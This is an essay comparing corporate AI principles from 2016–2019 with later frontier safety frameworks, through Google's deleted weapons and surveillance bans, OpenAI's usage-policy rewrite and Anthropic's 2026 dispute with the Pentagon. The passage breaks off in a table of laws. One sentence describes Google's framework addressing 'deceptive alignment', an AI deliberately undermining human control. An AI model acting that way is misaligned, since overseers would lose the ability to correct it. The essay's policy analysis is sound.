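# What Frontier Safety Frameworks Took from the Corporate AI Principles of 2016–2019, and What They Changed

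## The two kinds of document and how to compare them

AI principles are short public statements of the values a company means to follow when it builds and sells artificial intelligence. Technology companies wrote most of the well-known ones between 2016 and 2019. In a frontier safety framework, the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out how it will test the model for severe dangers, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do if the tests find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by March 2025.

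In both corporate AI principles and frontier safety frameworks, a company makes promises about its own conduct in its own words, and until recently no statute dealt with whether it kept them. Google and Microsoft have written both. Critics doubted that the principles restrained anyone, and the same criticism applies to the frameworks if they are only longer versions of the principles. If they are something else, we should be able to identify the difference.

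### AI principles

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit meant to "advance public understanding" of AI (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Its members subscribed to eight tenets, promising among other things to ensure that AI would "benefit and empower as many people as possible", to protect privacy, and to oppose uses of AI that would violate "international conventions or human rights" (Partnership on AI, *Tenets*). The last promise comes closest to a prohibition, but the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2016) remarked at the launch that it was unclear whether the members were ruling out work for government surveillance agencies, or online censorship, or neither.

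IBM followed in early 2017 with three principles in *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*: AI should augment human intelligence, IBM would make clear when and why it was applying AI, and it would help workers and students acquire new skills. In a later version, IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency, clients' ownership of their data became the second principle, transparency became the third, and skills moved into the text under the first. The later page does not mention the change.

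Microsoft's list is probably the best known. In their introduction to *The Future Computed* (2018), Smith and Shum announced the company's six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The book has more substance than the list suggests. To explain reliability, for example, it describes a hospital AI system that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others. The correlation was real, but only because doctors treat asthma patients sooner, and a hospital that trusted the system might have sent those patients home. Microsoft had clearly thought about how AI goes wrong, but the book says much less about what the company would have to do when it did.

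*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 84 such documents. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, while research institutes, professional bodies and charities had written many of the others. The paper grouped their contents into eleven values. None appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

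The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. Jobin and her co-authors found that writers who used the same word disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Responsibility is the clearest example. Few writers who invoked it defined it, and they variously named developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry" as the responsible party. On transparency, data protection offices and nonprofits tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. It was also unclear who should enforce the principles.

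### What critics said at the time

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, made the most systematic case against relying on such lists. The AI lists had converged on something close to the classic principles of medical ethics, which have a respectable record, and people found this encouraging. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and they answer to employers and shareholders.

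Part of his complaint was that the terms are vague. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people disagree about what they require. In its book, Microsoft took fairness to mean that people with similar symptoms or similar finances should get similar recommendations. Someone who thinks fairness requires making up for past disadvantage would reject that reading but could still sign the same principle. A company has promised very little until it chooses a reading, and the company itself makes that choice.

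Mittelstadt also found no proven method for turning a value into a decision. Medicine relies on ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of precedents for this. Developers had some design methods, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities, and using them in a company takes time and money that somebody has to approve.

Software engineers are also less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis which found that professional codes have a discernible effect on unethical conduct only where an organisation builds them into its culture and actively enforces them. He concluded that signing up to a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can immediately improve their reputation.

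Mittelstadt argued by comparison, and his evidence on codes comes from other professions. He did not follow any company's decisions to see whether its principles had altered them. He accepted that loose terms can be useful because they leave room to fit a requirement to the case, and he saw "some cause for hope" in the protests of Google's employees. He proposed binding and visible accountability structures, documentation of models, independent audits, and perhaps licences for the developers of high-risk systems. These remedies were specific enough to use in judging what came later.

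### What a frontier safety framework contains

The standard comparison of frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR is not neutral, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, but its comparison consists largely of quotations that anyone can check against the originals.

In a typical framework, the developer first describes a threat model, a plausible path from something the AI can do to a catastrophe. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes possible. It then runs evaluations, tests that should draw out the most the model can do, because underestimating the model would make it seem safer than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have particular safeguards in place before it proceeds, a rule known as an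 if-then commitment. Some safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run it. Others, such as filters and monitoring, make a released model harder to misuse. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds back the release and, in some frameworks, stops development.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available to them in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers, for example, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during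 development. "Meaningful" and "sufficiently" are vague, but testers can run an experiment with novices and argue about the result, which nobody could do with "benefit and empower".

METR counted nine elements across twelve frameworks, once in METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements* and again that December:

| Element | What the company sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
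| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 7 | 8 |
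| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | How it will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

These figures record only whether an element is present, so a weak clause counts as much as a strong one. The first row shows that three of the twelve companies, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds according to METR, although thresholds most clearly separate a framework from an ordinary statement of good intentions.

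In December 2025, METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six of these had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and IBM, an early author of AI principles, had only summarised its existing governance practices. Activity has since concentrated among the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously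 publish" a framework, though the developer still chooses much of what goes into it.

Frameworks are also much narrower than the principles were. The threats that recur in them are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among the risks they cover. In the documents that Jobin and her co-authors read, by contrast, harm mainly meant discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. The companies that wrote frameworks took up one of the five old values, the avoidance of harm, and restricted it mostly to catastrophes, rather than making each value precise. A company may well have made a better promise than before, but one that covers fewer kinds of harm.

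The old complaint that the principles were vague also applies to the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found commitments so loosely worded that an outsider has trouble telling whether a company has kept them. It would therefore be wrong to describe the principles as vague and the frameworks as precise.

### Five questions

A finer comparison is possible with five questions, which apply equally well to a value, a ban or a threshold:

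1. What triggers the promise?
2. What must the company then do?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response is good enough?
4. Whom must the company tell?
5. How can the company change the promise?

The first four questions draw on Mittelstadt's objections. A document needs a trigger and a required action to turn a value into a decision, and it needs a decider and an audience to create accountability. The fifth question matters more for frameworks than it did for principles, because companies revise frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and the current version 3.4. Frequent revision may be appropriate in a fast-moving field, but even an exactly worded promise does not bind a company much if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

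The fourth of the seven principles that Google announced in June 2018, "Be accountable to people", leaves all five questions unanswered. In two sentences, Google promised to design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and to keep its AI under "appropriate human direction and control". The promise covers every system at all times, so no particular event obliges anyone at Google to stop and check. Google's obligations depend on the word "appropriate", which could mean a feedback button or a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Google named nobody to decide which, and did not commit to reporting on its progress. CBS News, in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be accountable for conforming to its principles. Google also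 offered "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", but set out no procedure for making changes and no duty to give notice of them.

Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", so it is fair to put a lawyer's questions to one line of them. Even in 2018, companies could be more specific. In the same announcement, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, so employees at least knew what to refuse. Microsoft's book partly answered the question of who decides by describing a new internal committee of senior leaders, but it did not make clear whether the committee could stop anything.

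### Inheritance and resemblance

Two promises can be similar on all five questions without one having come from the other. To show that a framework inherited something from the principles, one needs evidence that a review body kept working under the new policy, that wording passed from one document into the next, or that staff who ran the old process then built the new one.

Microsoft provides a simple case of descent within the earlier period, stating in *Our approach to responsible AI* that the principles it wrote in 2016 "evolved into" the six of 2018. By contrast, a tenet of the Partnership on AI calls for AI that "operates within secure constraints", and eleven frameworks now have rules for securing model weights, but this overlap in vocabulary is no reason to think that anyone took the rules from the tenet. Evidence of descent also has weaknesses. A company may like to claim a long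 pedigree for a new policy, and people who move from an ethics committee to a safety team do not necessarily take the committee's methods with them.

Frameworks also drew on other sources, chiefly safety engineering, laboratory biosafety (Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the containment levels of biology laboratories) and the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The principles drew on some of the same sources, which makes it harder to tell what the frameworks took from the principles. For example, Microsoft recommended fail-safe design from "other engineering disciplines" in its 2018 book. Any similar idea in the framework it published seven years later may have come directly from engineering.

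## Google's list of banned applications, 2018 to 2025

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI, some of it supplied by Google, to analyse video from surveillance drones as a step towards choosing targets. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned the following month, while *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) says only "several" did. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* estimates that the contract was worth a few million dollars, so giving it up cost Google little. About a week before the principles came out, Google said that it would not renew the contract (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for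 weapons*, 2018). On 7 June Pichai published the seven principles, with a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue.

Google's employees therefore stopped Maven before the company had published any rule against it, so the list played no part in that decision, but it did play a part in a later one. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over the company's military work, credits the list in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) with Google's withdrawal from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the contract would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required. Even if the principles were only one of two reasons, they may have cost Google a chance at $10 billion, which is some evidence against Mittelstadt's complaint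 that signing up to a code costs a developer nothing.

### The four clauses

Google promised that it would "not design or deploy AI" in four areas, beginning with technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" means that enough benefit can offset any amount of harm. In the next sentence, Google said it would go ahead with a risky project if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and that it would add "appropriate safety constraints". Most of this entry in a list of banned applications therefore sets conditions for going ahead. Google had already made nearly the same promise in the first of its seven principles, so it could have removed the entry without changing its commitments.

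The weapons clause has no such balancing. Google ruled out weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating injury. This clearly excludes AI that steers a missile towards a person. Maven, which presumably prompted the clause, is a harder case. The purpose of software that labels vehicles and people in drone video is recognition, and a person looks at the labels and decides whether to fire. This could count as directly facilitating injury, because the military used the video for targeting, or as indirect help, because a person decides in between. The employees who signed the petition would have given the first answer, and a company lawyer could have defended the second. The word "principal" also exempts any product with many uses of which killing is a minor one, which includes most of what Google sells. "Implementation"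 might cover a general tool that a customer had built into a weapon, but Google did not explain the word.

The third clause barred only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and Google cited no norm. States spy on each other and on their own residents, and they disagree about the limits, so a company can usually conclude that a given programme breaks no universally accepted rule. National law does not reliably set a stricter limit. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans.

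The last clause covered technologies whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It is weaker than the Partnership on AI's similar tenet against violating "international conventions or human rights", because it would allow a system with a lawful purpose and unlawful results. Widely accepted principles are also harder to look up than conventions.

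Of the four, the weapons clause was the most definite promise, and it does better on the five questions than "Be accountable to people". A proposal to design or deploy a weapon triggered it, and Google then had to refuse, whatever the benefits. The other three answers are poor. The announcement did not name who would decide a product's principal purpose, although Google did set up internal reviews. Google did not promise to tell anyone when it refused a project or approved a doubtful one, so outsiders could not tell whether it applied the clause strictly or ignored it. It also set no procedure for changing the list. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* added the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve", but readers still did not know who could change the list or whether Google would announce a change.

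Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, asked that week what responsibility a developer keeps "once its products are released into the world", in remarks that the university's *Google CEO* (2018) reprinted. Her question has no clear answer in the list, which covers what Google designs and deploys, because a customer's later use is at most a borderline case of either. Google addressed the problem more directly in its seventh principle, where it promised to "limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" and to consider, among other factors, whether it was selling a general-purpose tool or a custom solution, a distinction that lasted longer than the list.

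### Facial recognition

In December 2018 Google made a promise that was narrower and more modern in form. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs "before working through important technology and policy questions". (An API lets a customer's software use a service.) Amazon was already selling such a product, so Google was giving up potential business.

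Under the if-then commitments in today's frameworks, a company likewise withholds something until a condition is met. But Walker gave no test for whether his condition had been met. He did not list the questions or say who would answer them, and a company can work through a question and answer it badly. Google could have lifted the restriction at any time by announcing that it had worked through the questions, or kept it forever, without anyone being able to show that it had broken its word. OpenAI's promise to hold back a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk is similarly vague, but the company has at least described the ability that triggers the promise and the kinds of safeguards that would end it.

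The frameworks also address a different risk. Google worried about what police forces or governments might do with facial recognition, which already worked well enough to sell. A framework's threshold depends instead on what a model can do in a test. No known document links Google's decision to the people who later wrote the frameworks, and conditional promises are so common in engineering and contracts that nobody needed Google's as a template.

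### From the company's conduct to the customer's

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (14 March 2023) set rules for the public, who could now use the company's generative AI directly. It forbade users to commit crimes with the models, produce malware, spam or sexually explicit material, incite violence, deceive people about where content came from, or track anyone without consent. It did not mention weapons or armed forces.

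Judging by its wording, at least one line in this policy descends from the 2018 principles. In the second principle, Google undertook to prevent "unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive characteristics", such as race and gender. The 2023 policy placed the duty on users instead, forbidding them to generate content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly those "related to sensitive or protected characteristics".

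Google rewrote the policy in December 2024. It said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update "does not introduce any new policies" and that enforcement would stay the same, but the two texts differ by more than this suggests. Google removed the line about unfair impacts. In 2023 users could not make automated decisions in fields such as employment, housing and finance. Under *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) they may, unless the decision has a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and no human supervises it. Google also gave itself the power to make exceptions to any rule "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The 2023 version had only one exception, for sexual content with a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose. Google may have been writing down what it already did, but the weighing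 of harms against benefits that had left the first clause of the 2018 list with little force now applied to the rules for users as well.

A user policy has advantages over a statement of principles. Google Cloud incorporates the policy, "as may be updated from time to time", into its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, so a customer who breaks a rule also breaks a contract. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations. Google described no such checks on its own conduct in 2018. But a user policy lets Google judge its customers without having anyone judge Google, and it doesn't limit what Google itself may build.

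OpenAI's explicit ban on military use was also a rule for users. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day, OpenAI published a rewritten policy that dropped "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. OpenAI now told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

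OpenAI first said that it wanted rules that were easier to read and remember. Its spokesman, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the harm rule covered all military use. The company then cited its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It told Army Technology that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old wording. The concern was fair, since a literal reading of "military and warfare" would also have barred routine office work in the army, but OpenAI could have dealt with it by adding an exception for defensive security work.

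Critics thought the company had weakened its position without admitting it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new version put "flexibility and compliance with the law" first, and that much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said that a rule about weapons still allows support for the command systems around them, and she considered it disingenuous to treat the two as separate. It is unclear whether the old ban ever restrained anyone, since OpenAI would not say in 2023 whether it would enforce it. But outsiders could check compliance by seeing whether a customer was an army, without having to argue about whether a particular use harmed others.

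| Text | Who must refrain | What it rules out on weapons and war |
|---|---|---|
| Google, principles, June 2018 | Google | Designing or deploying weapons, or other technology meant mainly to injure people |
| Google, user policy, March 2023 | Users | Content that facilitates, promotes or incites violence; no mention of weapons or the military |
| OpenAI, usage policy, before 10 January 2024 | Users | "Weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
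| OpenAI, usage policy, from 10 January 2024 | Users | Harm to others, with weapons as an example; no mention of the military |
| Google, user policy, December 2024 | Users | Content that facilitates violence or its incitement; no mention of weapons or the military |
| Google, principles, February 2025 | Google | Nothing specific |

No version of Google's user policy contains a weapons ban, so Google did not simply transfer its own ban to its customers. The policy's rule against tracking people without their consent roughly corresponds to the surveillance clause in Google's list. On paper the rule is stricter than the clause, because most state surveillance takes place without consent. The rules for users and the list for Google coexisted for almost two years before Google removed the list.

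### The deletion of 4 February 2025

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They replaced seven objectives and four exclusions with three tenets: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". They did not mention removing anything, and the words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in the post.

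Google gave three reasons for updating the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Other bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published common standards that companies could rely on. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

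These reasons for deleting the weapons ban vary in strength. AI's generality does make a "principal purpose" test awkward, but the old wording dealt with that by allowing general tools. The common standards are mostly about how to manage risk. Google mentioned the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, but that framework is voluntary and forbids no application, so it can hardly replace a prohibition. Only the argument from competition bears directly on weapons, and it is a case for Google doing more military work. Many people hold that respectable position, but Hassabis and Manyika did not say explicitly that they had adopted it.

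The new text kept parts of the old list. Google would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which repeats the language of the fourth clause without its prohibition. It would assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", as in the first clause. It would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology, a factor from the seventh principle. Only the clauses on weapons and surveillance, which had no balancing test, were dropped entirely. For prohibitions, Hassabis and Manyika pointed to Google's product policies and terms of use, which are rules for customers.

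Hassabis said in an interview after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to the AI publication Transformer. Turner replied that this cannot be true of a company that had listed things it would not do and then removed them. He also objected to the new test of benefits and harms, writing that a principle is "something you commit to in advance", so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. A promise to weigh each case rules nothing out, and nobody can catch a company breaking it. Turner rejected the appeal to democracy as well, arguing that even someone who thinks Western armies need AI to hold off authoritarian states can supply them for some purposes and refuse others.

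Turner had fought Google's military contracts from inside the company and lost, and his account of his colleagues' motives is one man's view. But his argument about the principles depends only on published texts. The strongest defense of Hassabis is that Google's practice may have stayed the same while its promises changed, though outsiders had no way to check this.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework covers

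Google published a revised Frontier Safety Framework on the same day and announced it in the same blog post. The framework did not replace the list. Google had issued the first version in 2024, while the list was still in force, and the revision included none of the deleted material. According to Google, the update added recommendations on protecting models against theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and an approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control.

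Other companies' frameworks do not replace Google's old bans either. The biological and chemical threats they cover overlap slightly with Google's old weapons clause, since a pathogen made to kill people is a weapon. But the threats that recur in METR's comparison do not include state surveillance or military use of conventional weapons.

The omission follows from the frameworks' focus on dangerous abilities, usually out of concern that a criminal or terrorist will acquire one. The 2018 clauses concerned the purpose for which somebody uses a technology, even if the technology is ordinary and the customer legitimate. Maven needed software that could identify objects in video, which would come nowhere near any threshold for catastrophe. A company could therefore take on Maven without breaking any promise in its framework.

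### Google's military work since the deletion

Google had returned to defence work well before 2025. In December 2022, with the list still on its website, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. After Google deleted the list, the work moved closer to combat. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. According to documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the prototypes would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and serve logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

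That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to Google's Gemini models for unclassified work. The portal had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million a day by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

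The agreement that caused the most trouble inside Google came on 27 April 2026, when the company amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. A Google spokesperson confirmed the amendment to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and Reuters summarised the leaked terms (*Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used for" either purpose. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

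Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's lacked even that. He added that the comparison could be misleading because OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. Google's 2026 wording also covers only surveillance inside the United States, whereas its 2018 surveillance clause ruled out surveillance that violates international norms anywhere.

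A user policy depends on the company being able to see what users do. The Next Web pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see the questions its models receive or what the military does with the answers. The benefits-and-harms test has the same problem, as Turner objected, because Google cannot weigh the consequences of uses it never learns about. Google defended the agreement to Reuters as access to its ordinary commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", and said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

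Read literally, the 2018 list probably would not have prevented the deal, because Gemini is a general-purpose product and injury is not its principal purpose. The deleted clause would more likely have caught a project that Google turned down. In February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that records show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner himself took this as a sign that the review can sometimes stop a project. This is a single case, and the public learned of it from a leak, but Google seems to have stopped roughly where the 2018 wording would have stopped it. Now that the clause is gone, the company can decide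 differently next time without breaking a published promise.

The employee pressure that had produced the list was also weaker by then. More than 580 employees, over twenty of them directors or vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and Google signed the deal a day later. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' leverage. Google's competitors were accepting similar terms, and Anthropic, the one that refused, was officially labelled a "supply chain risk". The protests that had given Mittelstadt some hope had been the only real means of enforcement in 2018, and Google had not replaced them with another.

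Several employees resigned instead. In August, when Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentioned their departures among the company's difficulties. In October Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Google responded that month that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), which cited the BBC.

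## Anthropic's usage restrictions and the US military, 2026

Google's weapons clause was a promise about its own conduct, so Google could delete it by editing a web page. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were contract terms that bound a customer, the US government, which wanted them removed in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

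### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

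This list was much narrower than Google's 2018 list. Google had ruled out weapons in general, whereas Anthropic objected only to lethal force without a human in control. Anthropic would presumably have allowed software like Maven's, because a person still decided whether to fire. Its surveillance clause protected only Americans, while Google's applied worldwide, at least on paper.

Anthropic also could enforce the list only through the contract, which is why Lin described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human intentions, running software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and making users agree to the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

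At a hearing in May, an appeals judge asked why Anthropic could not build the ban on autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. One difficulty is that a request to identify the vehicles in a picture can look the same whether the answer will inform an analyst or guide a missile.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

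In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In it he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

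Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which someone might tamper with military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later noted, the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

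Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies began ending their use of Claude. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March.

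### Who should decide what is acceptable

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In his public statement he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic trains and tests the model, so it has some standing to make this claim. But the objection would no longer apply once a model was sufficiently reliable.

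The objection to surveillance would still apply to better models. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law does not solve the problem. One example of lawful surveillance is the bulk purchase of personal data, which legal experts described to Nolan.

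The government could answer without defending either use, because it objected to a supplier having a say. In a February statement carried by WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike Amodei, an elected president and the officials he appoints answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how they use force.

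In practice, somebody also has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare, possibly during an operation. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A commander would have good reason to avoid a supplier who might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use. Lin noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

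The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Amodei accepted that and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker reason to forbid the Pentagon's contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. Allowing "all lawful uses" also raises the question of who decides, because the government's lawyers initially determine what is lawful, often in secret.

### Two laws and two rulings

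Hegseth invoked two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 9 March it filed both cases.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
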